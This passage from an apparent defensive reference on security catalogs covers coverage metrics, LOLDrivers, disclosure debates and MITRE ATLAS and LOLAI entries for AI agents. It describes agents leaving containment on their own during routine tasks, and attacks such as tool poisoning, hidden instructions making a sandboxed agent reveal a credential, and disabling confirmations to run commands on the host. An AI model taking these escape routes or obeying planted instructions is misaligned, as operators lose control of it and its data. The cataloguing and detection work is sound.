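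The Center for Threat-Informed Defense added ambiguous techniques to its guidance in May 2025, according to its *Changelog* (2025). It advises looking at three kinds of context. Technique-level context comes from the details of the action itself, chain-level context from other techniques that occur close to it, and peripheral context from circumstances such as the account and the time of day. For example, a check of the network settings means little on its own but deserves attention a minute after an unusual login.

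This advice requires logs, and few organizations can afford to keep all of them. In February 2026, Cunningham and Feffer published a method for choosing which to keep. They score each log source on how much detail it provides, how much data it produces and how quickly it reports. They also consider how hard it is to evade, how many ways of carrying out a technique it reveals and how much context it adds. They leave cost out of the score because it varies so much between organizations. The Center's member companies tested the scoring, but the announcement gives no figures for missed attacks or false alerts and includes a request for defenders to report their own.

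Many agent escapes would be ambiguous in this sense, because agents read files as part of their ordinary work and the logs alone would not show which files the operator meant to keep from them.

### Rules that survive small changes

Barr-Smith and colleagues got past most of the improved antivirus detections by changing the hostile program while keeping the method. The Center's project on this weakness, Summiting the Pyramid, is named after David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain." As Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) explain in *Summiting the Pyramid*, Bianco's idea is that attackers find it harder to evade defenders who detect their behavior. The Center's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) sorts the signals a rule can use into five levels.

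| Level | What the rule looks for | What an attacker has to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short-lived value, such as a file name | The value |
| 2 | A feature of a tool that the attacker brought along | The tool |
| 3 | A feature of a tool already on the system | The choice of tool, since attackers can less easily alter one that the organization manages |
| 4 | Behavior common to some ways of carrying out the technique | The way of carrying it out |
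| 5 | Behavior that every way of carrying it out requires | The technique itself |

For example, intruders often schedule a task to restart their program later. They can avoid a rule that detects the usual command-line scheduling tool by scheduling the task another way, but a rule that uses Windows' own record of new tasks is harder to avoid. In the library, a rule that matched the name of the holiday calendar would fail as soon as the agent opened a different file, while one that flagged every read outside the permitted folder would still work.

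A signal that attackers can't avoid may also be common in normal use. Windows may create thousands of the same kind of record for legitimate tasks. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) therefore scores a rule on robustness, which is how hard it is to evade, and precision, which is how well it separates hostile activity from normal activity. A rule that matches a particular file name can be very precise but hardly robust.

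Feffer also proposes replacing the green cell with the fraction of a technique's known implementations that the rules detect. An "implementation" is a distinct way of carrying out a technique, ignoring incidental details such as which group used it or how it named its files. If the rules detect two of eight known implementations, the team reports 2/8. This is close to the procedure coverage in the invented case, but it counts procedures that differ only trivially as one.

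The Center built the lists of implementations by using a language model to break down ATT&CK's examples and the tests in Atomic Red Team, a public library of small simulated attacks. It also released a calculator that automatically scores rules written in the Sigma format. In *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, the Center examined 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone do not show the depth or quality of coverage. The calculator scores only the text of the rules, so a team still has to check that its systems collect the logs the rules need.

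Running a simulated attack provides that check, but one successful test can also mislead. *Part 13* (2024), from the security company SpecterOps' series on detection, compares two public rules for the same technique, one that depends on the kind of tool and one that looks for the behavior. A test with the expected tool could set off both rules. The difference would appear only when the test was repeated with another kind of tool.

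### Coverage as a target

People who have to report a percentage have a reason to raise it with as little work as possible. In the invented case, the company could write ten weak rules, each detecting one rarely used procedure from one of the ten uncovered techniques. This would raise coverage by technique from 80% to 100%, but coverage by procedure only from 35% to 40%, and the weighted figure might not change. Writing ten rules for popular procedures in techniques already colored green would stop more attacks but leave coverage by technique at 80%.

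MITRE's *Get Started* advises against trying to cover everything, and tells users not to shout "Bingo" and color a cell green after identifying just one way to carry out a technique. *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*, from the market research company Forrester, also objects to using ATT&CK as a checklist, because few individual actions are malicious in themselves and a team that ticks off techniques one by one may end up with alerts that nobody can act on.

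It is less clear how often people write rules just to fill the chart. Virkud and colleagues found that low-priority rules inflated coverage figures, but vendors still left about half of ATT&CK uncovered despite a financial incentive to cover more. Marketing staff at one vendor welcomed the study because it countered the emphasis on coverage in product reviews. The pressure to increase coverage may come more from buyers and auditors than from the people who write the rules.

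### Estimating what a list omits

A coverage figure doesn't account for techniques missing from the list. MITRE stresses that its matrix documents only observed behavior, and that attackers may use methods nobody has documented yet. Its staff told Virkud and colleagues that the most common misconception they encountered was that ATT&CK is complete.

Capture–recapture is a rough way to estimate what is missing. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. Software engineers have applied the same calculation to errors that several reviewers find independently in one program.

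Suppose that two teams separately search the same sandbox for weaknesses (the numbers are again invented). One finds 20 and the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found half of all the weaknesses that exist, there are 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different weaknesses between them, so about 5 remain.

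The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice, people with similar training tend to find the same easy ones. If the two lists had 14 weaknesses in common, the estimated total would be about 21, the number the teams had already found. They might conclude that they had found every weakness because they had searched in the same places.

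Virkud and colleagues' data suggest that this worry is realistic. They ranked the techniques in each commercial product by share of rules, and the correlations between the rankings were 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order. Writing rules is a different job from searching for weaknesses, but the result shows that separate teams can have similar preferences. It is therefore safer to treat a capture–recapture estimate as a minimum. The estimate also applies only to the sandbox as it was during the search, because a new tool or network connection could add weaknesses that neither team could have found.

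### What defenders can do with an incomplete list

Defenders who accept these objections can still use the catalog to find gaps. An empty cell means that a team has no labeled rule for a known technique, and the team can then decide whether it needs one. That is often more informative than a green cell, which is weak evidence of protection. Strom and colleagues recommend ATT&CK for finding such gaps, even though they consider full coverage unrealistic. They also expect anyone who maps rules to a technique to be able to explain which procedures the rules detect.

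Comparing several rule collections makes the gaps in each easier to interpret. In Virkud and colleagues' data, 138 of the 191 techniques (72%) had a rule in at least one of the three commercial products. Elastic covered 92 of these. Competitors had rules for the other 46, which suggests that detecting them was at least feasible. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the rules for each technique in four public collections, so a team with no rule for a technique can use it to find rules to adapt.

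Virkud and colleagues recommend that organizations also share which rules raise false alerts, since the causes are often the same across organizations. They knew of no security product that collected this information systematically.

An agent catalog would not need to be complete for this use either. An evaluator with a list of 20 known kinds of escape might discover that nobody had checked the sandbox for folders shared too widely, and could check for them that day without knowing how many other kinds of escape exist.

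## LOLDrivers and the dispute over publishing attack techniques

Living Off The Land Drivers (LOLDrivers) is a public catalog of Windows drivers that attackers misuse. Defenders can turn its entries into rules that block the files, which can help prevent an attack, whereas a detection rule written from LOLBAS or ATT&CK can raise an alert that somebody still has to respond to. The site also offers the vulnerable drivers for download, which makes it relevant to a decades-long dispute among security specialists over whether publishing an attack method helps defenders more than attackers.

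A driver is a program that lets an operating system control a device, such as a graphics card. Many Windows drivers run in the kernel, where security software has little power to stop them. Windows therefore accepts a kernel driver only if Microsoft has digitally signed it after checking its origin and testing it. Signed drivers can still have bugs. Attackers often exploit these bugs to shut down security software, according to *Exploiting Vulnerable Drivers* (ericlaw, 2026), a post by a Microsoft Defender employee. If the victim's computer has no suitable driver, the attackers install one themselves.

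### What an entry contains

*About Living Off The Land Drivers* lists Michael Haag, Jose Enrique Hernandez and Nasreddine Bencherchali as the people behind LOLDrivers. Each had worked on a similar collection, Haag as a co-founder of Atomic Red Team, Hernandez as a maintainer of LOLBAS and Bencherchali as a maintainer of Sigma. Anyone can propose an entry through GitHub. LOLDrivers had 713 entries in late October 2026. The maintainers classified ten of the twelve newest drivers as vulnerable and the other two as malicious.

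A typical entry is *GameDriverX64.sys* (Haag, 2026), which describes a signed driver for a computer game. Public reports had linked the driver to intrusions by DragonForce, a ransomware group. The entry provides:

- the driver's publisher and its hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from the contents of the file;
- the CVE number of the flaw and a link to a report of the attacks;
- detection rules for Sigma, for Microsoft's logging tool Sysmon and for YARA, which recognizes files by patterns in their contents;
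- an example command for loading the driver;
- a link for downloading the driver, with a warning that it is vulnerable.

Defenders can use the download to test their block rule, and attackers can use it to avoid searching for the driver. That search might not take long, since many of these drivers are commercial products available elsewhere. The catalog also has ties to a business. The entry advertises MagicSword, a commercial product that blocks listed drivers and is free for up to 100 computers, and the project keeps its code under MagicSword's GitHub account.

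Software can use much of the catalog directly. LOLDrivers supplies signatures for the antivirus program ClamAV and a policy that makes Windows block listed drivers. Degasperi (2026) describes a monitoring system that downloads the catalog automatically and raises an alert when a computer loads a listed driver. Degasperi downloaded the data every hour for testing but considers once a day enough.

Vulnerable drivers are easier to block than Certutil, which administrators need. A vulnerable driver is one version of one file, and most companies can do without it, often because the manufacturer has released a corrected version. They can block the file without having to judge whether a particular use looks suspicious. But a rule based on a hash stops only that file, so it belongs near the bottom of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's scale of robustness. Attackers can switch to another driver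 that Windows will accept, and the size of the catalog suggests that they have many to choose from.

### Microsoft's own block list

Microsoft maintains a list of vulnerable drivers that the Windows kernel blocks. According to ericlaw, Microsoft's security software, Defender, adds two protections. One stops programs from saving a listed driver to the disk, so a device's installer fails immediately instead of the device failing later. Companies can run this rule in a test mode first to see what it would affect (Microsoft, 2021). The other is ordinary antivirus detection, which suits only drivers that attackers are exploiting and that have little legitimate use.

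Windows' driver blocklist has been on by default since the 2022 update of Windows 11. It covers third-party drivers that have known flaws, behave maliciously or get around Windows' security model. Microsoft normally updates the list with each major Windows release, once or twice a year, and offers the newest version as an optional update.

For almost three years, many computers did not receive new versions of Microsoft's vulnerable driver blocklist. According to The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for THREE YEARS*, the security researcher Will Dormann found in 2022 that a fully patched version of Windows 10 still had a list dated December 12, 2019. Windows kept using the copy that came with the installed version, although Microsoft had written in 2020 that Windows Update delivered the list to devices. After Dormann posted the finding, Microsoft rewrote its documentation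 and added a manual download. In October 2022, it released an update that gave older versions of Windows the same list as Windows 11.

Microsoft had written rules to block the dangerous drivers, but the rules did not reach the computers. A better catalog would not have solved this problem. Somebody had to check an actual machine to find it, as Dormann did. Similarly, publishing a check for agent sandboxes would protect nobody until operators ran it.

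The driver blocklist on most computers is still shorter than the one Microsoft publishes. Mondoo's *CVE-2022-50238* records this gap as a vulnerability, noting that some published entries were missing from devices for longer than the expected monthly updates. Microsoft says blocking a driver can make a device malfunction or, in rare cases, crash Windows, so it gives ordinary users a smaller list and lets organizations apply the full one at their own risk. LOLDrivers warns that known risky drivers can still load, but it bases this on its records of individual samples, not on a live comparison with Microsoft's list. Its twelve newest entries all list whether Windows lets the driver load as "Unknown."

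The volunteers can add a driver quickly because they are not responsible if blocking it breaks someone's computer. Microsoft has to be more cautious, but its list protects people who have never heard of vulnerable drivers. A company with staff to test the effects of blocking can use both lists.

### Full and coordinated disclosure

The older part of the dispute concerns vulnerabilities that the vendor has not yet fixed. Under full disclosure, the person who finds one publishes the details immediately. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes once the vendor releases a fix or a deadline passes.

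Supporters of full disclosure point out that the finder cannot know whether attackers have already discovered the flaw. If they have, secrecy leaves only the victims uninformed. Vendors may also ignore a private report, whereas a public demonstration proves that the flaw is real and embarrasses them into fixing it. Until they do, administrators who know about the flaw can disconnect the product or turn off the affected feature.

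Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that most people can't do much until there is a patch. Early publication informs everybody, but attackers are better placed to act on it. A deadline keeps pressure on a slow vendor without giving attackers the details on the first day.

The compromise works less well for a method that misuses an ordinary feature. The vendor may have nothing to patch, so nobody knows how long to wait before publishing. *A Push Toward Transparency* (McGuire, 2018) explains that SpecterOps often releases its research on attack methods as soon as it is finished, but makes an exception for vulnerabilities that call for private reporting.

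### The argument over offensive security tools

In 2019 Andrew Thompson of the security company Mandiant renewed the argument with an essay on offensive security tools, which are programs that carry out attacks so that testers can find weaknesses. Thompson accepted that such tools serve "the interests of security," as Miessler quotes the essay in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*. Thompson objected to putting them on the public internet, where anyone could take them. In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill (2020) asks whether it is ethical to make attacks easy for people who could not otherwise carry them out.

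Bejtlich, in *Security community tools help intruders*, makes the fullest case against unrestricted release. Developing an attack tool takes time and money, and defenders have long tried to make intrusions more expensive. A free tool removes much of that expense. It also makes an intruder harder to identify, because investigators can learn little from a program that everybody uses. Above all, it lets ordinary criminals attack anyone with abilities comparable to those of the most skilled groups, which are few and attack a limited number of targets. Bejtlich accepts that testers also use the tools to find and correct real weaknesses, but objects that people who release them often act as if publication does defenders no harm.

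The best reply is that restrictions do not keep tools from serious attackers. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), written in answer to Thompson, gives the example of Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool whose maker checked its buyers. Even so, most Cobalt Strike servers visible on the internet ran pirated copies. Even the US National Security Agency lost control of its attack tools when a group called the Shadow Brokers published them. Restrictions would therefore mainly affect small organizations, students and volunteers, who could no longer test their systems with the tools attackers have.

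The reply also argues that public tools are easier to detect because security companies can study them. This is plausible for a well-known program, but the antivirus products that Barr-Smith and colleagues tested missed most attacks even though the methods were public.

scriptjunkie (2019), in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, collects points from both sides, including a practical objection to voluntary restraint. Most people who release tools already believe that sharing is right, so an appeal to hold back would probably change little. Bejtlich is equally pessimistic about persuading them.

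The most concrete example of a benefit comes from SpecterOps. In 2015 several members of the SpecterOps team created Empire, an attack tool built on PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language for administrators. McGuire writes that Empire and similar projects helped Microsoft decide which protections to add, such as recording the text of scripts as they run. By 2018, according to McGuire, PowerShell had become less attractive to attackers. The company has kept its position. In *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, Frank (2026) again credits public PowerShell research with giving defenders behavior they could reproduce and learn to detect. But Frank also expects AI to leave defenders less time to understand a finding before attackers use it.

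Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. SpecterOps sells simulated attacks, and Bejtlich was working for Corelight, a network monitoring company. But they agree on publishing countermeasures together with tools. Bejtlich asks researchers to do this, and McGuire says SpecterOps does. LOLBAS and LOLDrivers do the same when they publish detection rules beside the misuse they describe.

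Defenders still need time to put the countermeasures in place. McGuire reassures researchers that publishing a method rarely makes it useless right away, so both testers and attackers can usually keep using it for a while.

### Which groups use the public tools

Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, wrote that the dispute had produced "very little evidence" for either view. Litvak, then a researcher at the security company Intezer, set out to measure how widely attackers had adopted public tools.

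Litvak explains in *The OST map* that the study looked for reused code in malware. It compiled public attack projects in many configurations, since the same source code can produce different machine code, and then searched malware for the resulting patterns. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that Litvak checked 80 projects against thousands of samples that security companies had already attributed to particular groups. For another 29 tools, which were scripts, Litvak relied on those companies' published reports.

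Groups of every level, from ransomware gangs to government agencies, used public tools. They most often adopted code for inserting a program into another program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely. Empire, which SpecterOps cites as a success for defenders, was among the leading remote-control tools these groups used.

Some attackers copied code without understanding it and left revealing traces. State-backed groups could be subtler. Turla, for example, used the public tool Metasploit for its first step into a network. If the attempt failed, investigators would find only a program anybody could have used, which supports Bejtlich's point about identification.

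Defenders also benefited from the reuse. In June 2020 Intezer searched for code that used one public software library and found malware from the Lazarus group that almost no security product had detected. The search would not have found the malware if Lazarus had written its own code instead of using the library.

Litvak's map shows that attackers used the tools, but not what they would have done without them. Some would have written their own, and others might have attacked fewer victims or given up. The map also counts groups and tools, not attacks or damage. It probably overstates the share of public code, because researchers recognize code they already have more easily than code they have never seen. Litvak also didn't measure how many weaknesses testers fixed with the same tools. Litvak remained undecided overall but had particular doubts about complete remote-control tools, which give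 an intruder most of what an attack requires.

A catalog entry usually gives attackers much less than such a tool. LOLBAS provides short examples, but an attacker still needs a plan and access to the computer. LOLDrivers goes further by supplying the vulnerable driver file, but not a finished program for exploiting it.

### Exploits before and after a patch

Studies of vulnerabilities have larger samples and clearer dates. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 numbered vulnerabilities over six years. Only 3,164 had public exploit code, which demonstrates an attack or carries it out. The median time to publication for these was two days, but a minority took so long that the mean was 91 days.

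These figures cover the publication of exploit code, not attacks, but they do show that a defender who waits for a public exploit before starting work will often have no head start.

The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, compared exploit publication with attacks in Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021). Kenna, which sold software for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, commissioned the report and supplied data from nearly 500 organizations. Fortinet contributed records of attempted attacks. The analysis covered 59,695 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, 3.7% had been exploited in real attacks, and 1.3% fell into both groups. The chance that attackers had used a vulnerability was therefore:

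with public exploit code: 1.3 ÷ 6.5 = 20%

without it: (3.7 − 1.3) ÷ (100 − 6.5) ≈ 2.6%

Among exploited vulnerabilities, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organizations. However, about two-thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities had no known public code.

The report also found that attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when an exploit was published before the patch rather than after it. An edition with less data had put the difference at 47 days, and the figure grows with the length of the period observed, so the finding that attacks came earlier is more reliable than the estimate of how much earlier.

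Cyentia then tested two arguments for early release, and its data supported neither. One is that a public exploit makes people fix a flaw sooner, but organizations took an average of 63 days when the exploit came first and 53 when the patch did. The other is that attacks only seem to start earlier because defenders can detect them earlier, but security companies tended to release detection signatures later when the exploit preceded the patch. Cyentia concluded that early release helps attackers more than defenders, and recommended coordinated disclosure with extra time for installing the patch before anyone publishes an exploit. It praised Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities, for adding 30 days for this purpose.

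This is good evidence against the claim that early exploits generally speed up repairs, but weaker evidence that publication causes the additional attacks. People who write exploits and people who attack computers both prefer easy flaws in popular software, so exploits and attacks would coincide even if attackers never read what researchers published. In some cases, a researcher may write the exploit after studying an attack. The report states that it ruled out every other explanation, but the two it tested concern repair and detection, not the choice of vulnerabilities. A stronger study would compare similar flaws in the same product, some with a published exploit and some without.

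An earlier edition, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, looked at 473 vulnerabilities exploited in 2019. Exploit code was available for over half of them by the day they became public, but patches were available for more than 80%. Coordination often provided a fix in time, and the remaining delay was in installing it. But in a 2023 study, McDaniel and colleagues found that coordinated disclosure across a varied set of vendors worked less well than researchers had thought. They followed attacks on 63 vulnerabilities over two years using an internet telescope, a set of cloud servers that records uninvited traffic.

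More recent figures suggest that attackers have become faster. StackHawk (2026), a company that sells security testing software, cites Google's finding that attackers exploited 12% of already-disclosed vulnerabilities within a day of the patch and 56% within a month. StackHawk also discusses an average time from disclosure to exploitation that has fallen below zero, so attacks tend to begin before the vulnerability is public. Publication cannot have caused those first attacks, but it may have helped them spread.

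The negative average may be too low because the data don't yet include vulnerabilities from 2026 that attackers will first exploit years later. StackHawk acknowledges this bias but argues that it can only pull the average toward zero. That is wrong if the data mix early and late attacks. Suppose attackers exploit two vulnerabilities 10 days before disclosure and a third 50 days after it. The average is 10 days after disclosure, but until the third attack happens, it appears to be 10 days before.

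### When publication favors defenders

None of these studies covers a feature that nobody will patch, so their results do not transfer directly to a technique catalog. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a more general way to think about the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI research, but they started by asking why disclosing software vulnerabilities often helps defenders.

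Part of their answer is that a vendor can usually repair software and send the same patch to every user. If the vendor has had time to prepare the patch, users learn from the publication that they should install it. They warn AI researchers not to assume that publishing other kinds of knowledge helps in the same way, because some misuse has no comparable fix. Their factors can be phrased as five questions, and the answers differ between the two catalogs.

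| Question | A driver in LOLDrivers | A system tool in LOLBAS |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have known anyway? | Some already did if the entry comes from an intrusion report; others may learn of it | Less certain, since an entry does not require a real attack |
| Can they use what they read? | The download and the example reduce the work | The examples reduce the work |
| Will more people look for a defense? | Yes, volunteers write rules and block policies | Yes, volunteers write detection rules |
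| Is there an effective defense? | Usually, by blocking the file | Often only detection, with false alerts |
| Can it reach those who need it? | Through an import or Microsoft's list, with delays | Each organization has to adapt the rules |

By this standard, LOLDrivers has the stronger case for publication, even though it distributes the vulnerable files. Its entries often lead to a simple defense, and many describe drivers that attackers have already used. The case is weaker when no attacker is known to have used a driver and a maintainer adds it before Microsoft or the manufacturer can respond. The download link is also harder to justify than the hashes, because defenders need the hashes to block the driver and the hashes do not contain it.

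Shevlane and Dafoe don't weight the factors, so two people can give the same answers to all five questions and still disagree about whether to publish. Their comparison covers only misuse and omits other benefits of publishing, such as helping newcomers learn the trade. It is most useful for finding the factual question behind a disagreement. For example, Thompson's critics think serious attackers would get the tools anyway, while Bejtlich thinks many would not.

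For agent escapes, the answers would vary with the kind of failure. Maintainers could immediately publish a general warning about folders shared too widely, because attackers would learn little from it and operators can act on it at once. They could withhold an entry on an unpatched flaw in widely used sandbox software until a patch is available, because most operators would have to wait for the vendor while attackers, and possibly agents, could read the details. If the cause is a permission that is too broad, the decision could depend on what customers can do for themselves, such as turning the feature off until the designers narrow the permission.

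## MITRE ATLAS and LOLAI, catalogs that now cover AI agents

Two catalogs cover AI agents directly. MITRE ATLAS, which is closely related to ATT&CK, covers attacks on AI systems and has an entry for breaking out of a container. LOLAI, a much smaller community project modeled on LOLBAS, lists agents that attackers can misuse. Both catalogs treat the agent as an attacker's target or tool, so neither has an obvious place for an agent that leaves its containment when nobody is attacking.

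### What ATLAS records

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, the catalog had 16 tactics, 14 of which came from ATT&CK, along with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. The July 2026 release (MITRE, 2026) also has 16 tactics, and 14 link to an ATT&CK counterpart. The other two concern getting access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practice on.

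A technique's entry gives a description, the kinds of system it applies to, any matching ATT&CK technique and a rating of the evidence. Mitigations have their own entries, which link to the techniques they address. Case studies break an attack into steps and link each step to a technique.

An ATLAS case shows how an attacker combined several techniques, whereas a LOLBAS entry shows individual misuses of one program. One ATLAS case covers Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. MITRE divides the attack into four steps: users of the message board 4chan could talk to Tay over Twitter, Tay learned from those conversations, the users fed it racist and offensive language, and Tay began repeating such language to other people. Microsoft shut Tay down within 24 hours of launch.

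MITRE labels each case as an incident or an exercise. In an exercise, researchers usually carry out the attack themselves. Of the 20 newest cases in the July 2026 release, 17 are exercises, which are better evidence of what is possible than of what attackers usually do.

### The maturity field

In September 2025 MITRE added a "technique maturity" field, which records the level of evidence behind a technique. All three of the field's values appear within one ATLAS technique, agent tool poisoning, in which an attacker rigs a tool that an agent uses.

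| Maturity | Evidence | Example from agent tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | The tool returns results meant to mislead the agent |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system | The tool's description contains hostile instructions |
| Realized | A threat actor used it in a real incident | The tool's code secretly does something extra |

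LOLBAS has no maturity field. ATT&CK has less need for one because it concentrates on observed attacks, but a catalog of agent escapes that did the same would start out very short. A maturity field lets maintainers include early research without presenting it as common practice. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets readers sort the ATLAS matrix by maturity.

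The ratings can still be misleading. MITRE gives agent tool poisoning a single rating, "Realized," so a defender who reads only that rating might think attackers have already used all three forms. The rating also doesn't show how often attackers use a technique, because a single incident is enough for the highest rating.

### How ATLAS came to cover agents

The September 2025 release also added 15 techniques and sub-techniques. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, contributed to 14 of them, drawing on its own open-source list of attacks. The new techniques include planting false information in an agent's memory, changing its settings, finding out which tools and data it can use, and sending data out through its tools. The last fits the Claude Cowork case well, so ATLAS can already describe some escapes if an attacker set them off.

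In early 2026 MITRE investigated OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and contact through chat apps. The team matched reported attacks to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). Blocking one of these techniques should let defenders stop several kinds of attack at once.

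ATLAS has four OpenClaw cases, dated from January 25 to February 3, 2026. MITRE entered all four on February 6, so it can add cases quickly. Sundar calls the events incidents, but the catalog labels all four as exercises because security researchers carried them out. Exercises can still involve real users. In one, a researcher published a rigged OpenClaw add-on to warn people of the danger, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. It is uncertain whether criminals will rely on the same chokepoints as researchers.

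By May 2026 MITRE had moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter credit much of the growth to Secure AI, a project that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in 2024 with member companies, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and several banks. The project helped update the catalog and add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. It also helped produce the first "rapid response report," a format for analyzing new AI security incidents quickly.

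ATT&CK now partly overlaps with ATLAS. According to MITRE, the October 2026 version of ATT&CK added techniques that target or use AI, and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Anyone starting a separate catalog of escapes would have to link its entries to both ATT&CK and ATLAS.

### The "Escape to Host" entry

The ATLAS technique closest to agent containment escape is "Escape to Host" (AML.T0105), which MITRE created on January 30, 2026. It describes an adversary who breaks out of a container or virtual machine to reach the host. Its opening paragraph is the same as the one in MITRE's older ATT&CK entry, *Escape to Host*. The ATLAS version adds a short paragraph about AI, with one example in which the adversary changes an agent's settings so that its tools run on the host instead of in the sandbox.

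MITRE rates the technique "Demonstrated." In an OpenClaw case that closely matches the example, the security company DepthFirst showed that an attacker could take control of the agent after its user clicked a malicious link, turn off the requests for confirmation and run commands outside the container. The flaw has a CVE number, so the case can be recorded in both a vulnerability list and a technique catalog.

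MITRE tags the entry "Enterprise," a label for ordinary company systems, rather than "Agentic AI," so a reader who selected only the techniques tagged for agents would miss it.

Microsoft's researchers examined a version of Claude Code that runs automatically in software projects on GitHub. The agent ran commands inside a sandbox but read files outside it, and hidden instructions could make it reveal a login credential. Microsoft reported the problem to Anthropic on April 29, 2026. Anthropic fixed it on May 5, and Microsoft published its account a month later.

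The agent had reached data that its containment should have protected, so the case meets this reference's definition of an escape. MITRE links it to a technique for collecting credentials through an agent's tools, not to "Escape to Host." That makes sense for a catalog organized by what attackers want, since the researchers obtained a credential and did not take over the host. But an evaluator who looked under "Escape to Host" for ways sandboxes fail would not find this case, even though it suggests a simple check of whether the sandbox covers every tool the agent has.

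The ATLAS entry also has no field for detection. Readers have to follow the link to ATT&CK, where MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Escape to Host* (2025) has four sets of detection guidance. One set describes how to look for containers that start with unusual access to the host, followed by activity on the host. This should catch some escapes by agents, but it might miss the example in the ATLAS entry, because an agent whose settings allow its tools to run on the host may never start an unusual container.

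The 21 lowest-numbered mitigations in ATLAS, which include vulnerability scanning and automatic filters, are not linked to "Escape to Host." Later mitigations include measures written for agents, such as human approval for risky actions, and are more likely to apply. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalog of defensive methods with its own page for the ATLAS technique. In August 2026 that page, MITRE's *Escape to Host*, still had no defensive information and invited readers to contribute some.

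For now, "Escape to Host" is mainly useful as a common label. Two teams can use its number to confirm that they mean the same kind of event, but it offers little to an evaluator who wants a list of things to test in a sandbox.

### When nobody is attacking

The description of every ATLAS tactic begins with "The adversary." That wording suits the Cowork and OpenClaw cases but not the Siren tests or the invented library, where the agents were only trying to finish routine tasks.

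MITRE comes closest to this problem in its "Deploy AI Agent" entry, about attackers who launch an agent inside a victim's network. MITRE notes that such an agent may make its own decisions, which means "a loss of control for the adversary." A company can lose control of its own agent in the same way, but the entry covers only the attacker's loss. MITRE also lists model alignment, which means training a model to follow human goals and values, as a mitigation. It is meant in part to keep an agent's actions within the assigned task. That would help with an agent that oversteps on its own, although ATLAS presents mitigations as defenses against attackers' techniques.

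The July 2026 release includes no case studies of that year's evaluation incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic. This may only be due to timing. MITRE entered the OpenClaw cases within two weeks but took almost a year to add an August 2025 demonstration against Google's Gemini assistant.

If MITRE does add the evaluation incidents, it will have to make some awkward choices to fit them into its format. Anthropic's case began as a test, which favors the label "exercise," but the breaches of three companies were real, which favors "incident." Each case also names an actor. In the twenty newest cases, the actor is a person, a group or an organization, except for one that MITRE lists as unknown. For Anthropic's case, the maintainers could enter Claude, Anthropic or nobody, and each choice would suggest a different view of who was responsible.

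A partial precedent is an older ATLAS entry on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had set up its private code storage so that anyone could register an account. MITRE labels the case an incident and names the researchers who discovered the mistake as the actor. ATLAS can therefore record a wrong setting, but in this case an outsider took advantage of it.

The maturity field has the same limitation. MITRE labels a technique "Realized" only after a threat actor has used it in an incident that targets an AI system. An agent's unprompted escape would not count, even if it caused real damage, so "Escape to Host" could remain "Demonstrated" after several real escapes. Readers might underestimate how often containment fails in practice.

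The absence of an attacker may matter less for detection than for prevention. If a program that belongs in a container starts running on the host, somebody should investigate whatever the cause, and the same rule can raise the alert. To prevent attacks, defenders can filter hostile instructions and block the server that receives stolen data, but neither measure helps when the agent is pursuing its assigned task with no attacker involved. Evaluators would instead want to know what the task was, what the agent's instructions permitted and what it lacked inside the sandbox. An ATLAS case can mention these details in its description, but it has no fields for them, so they would be hard to search or count.

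### LOLAI

LOLAI stands for Living Off The Land AI. The project's stated inspirations are LOLBAS, GTFOBins, LOLDrivers and LOLRMM, which catalogs the remote management software that LOLBAS mostly leaves out.

In January 2026, LOLAI's *Living Off The Land AI* listed ten products. Four were AI code editors, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot Chat, five were categorized as autonomous agents, and one was OpenAI's command-line tool, Codex CLI. Claude Code and OpenClaw were not listed. In March the list still had ten products, and their entries referred to a total of 18 MITRE techniques.

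According to LOLAI, each entry includes:

- the agent's capabilities, the systems it runs on and the privileges it needs;
- documented ways to abuse it, with examples;
- the matching ATT&CK techniques;
- the logs, settings and other traces that an investigator could examine;
- methods of detection and prevention;
- references to research and known vulnerabilities.

LOLAI is a better starting point for a defender than "Escape to Host" because it lists the traces and countermeasures alongside the misuse. LOLAI says it does not publish "active 0-day vulnerabilities," which are flaws that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix. Its information comes from public sources or authorized research, and it coordinates with vendors "when appropriate."

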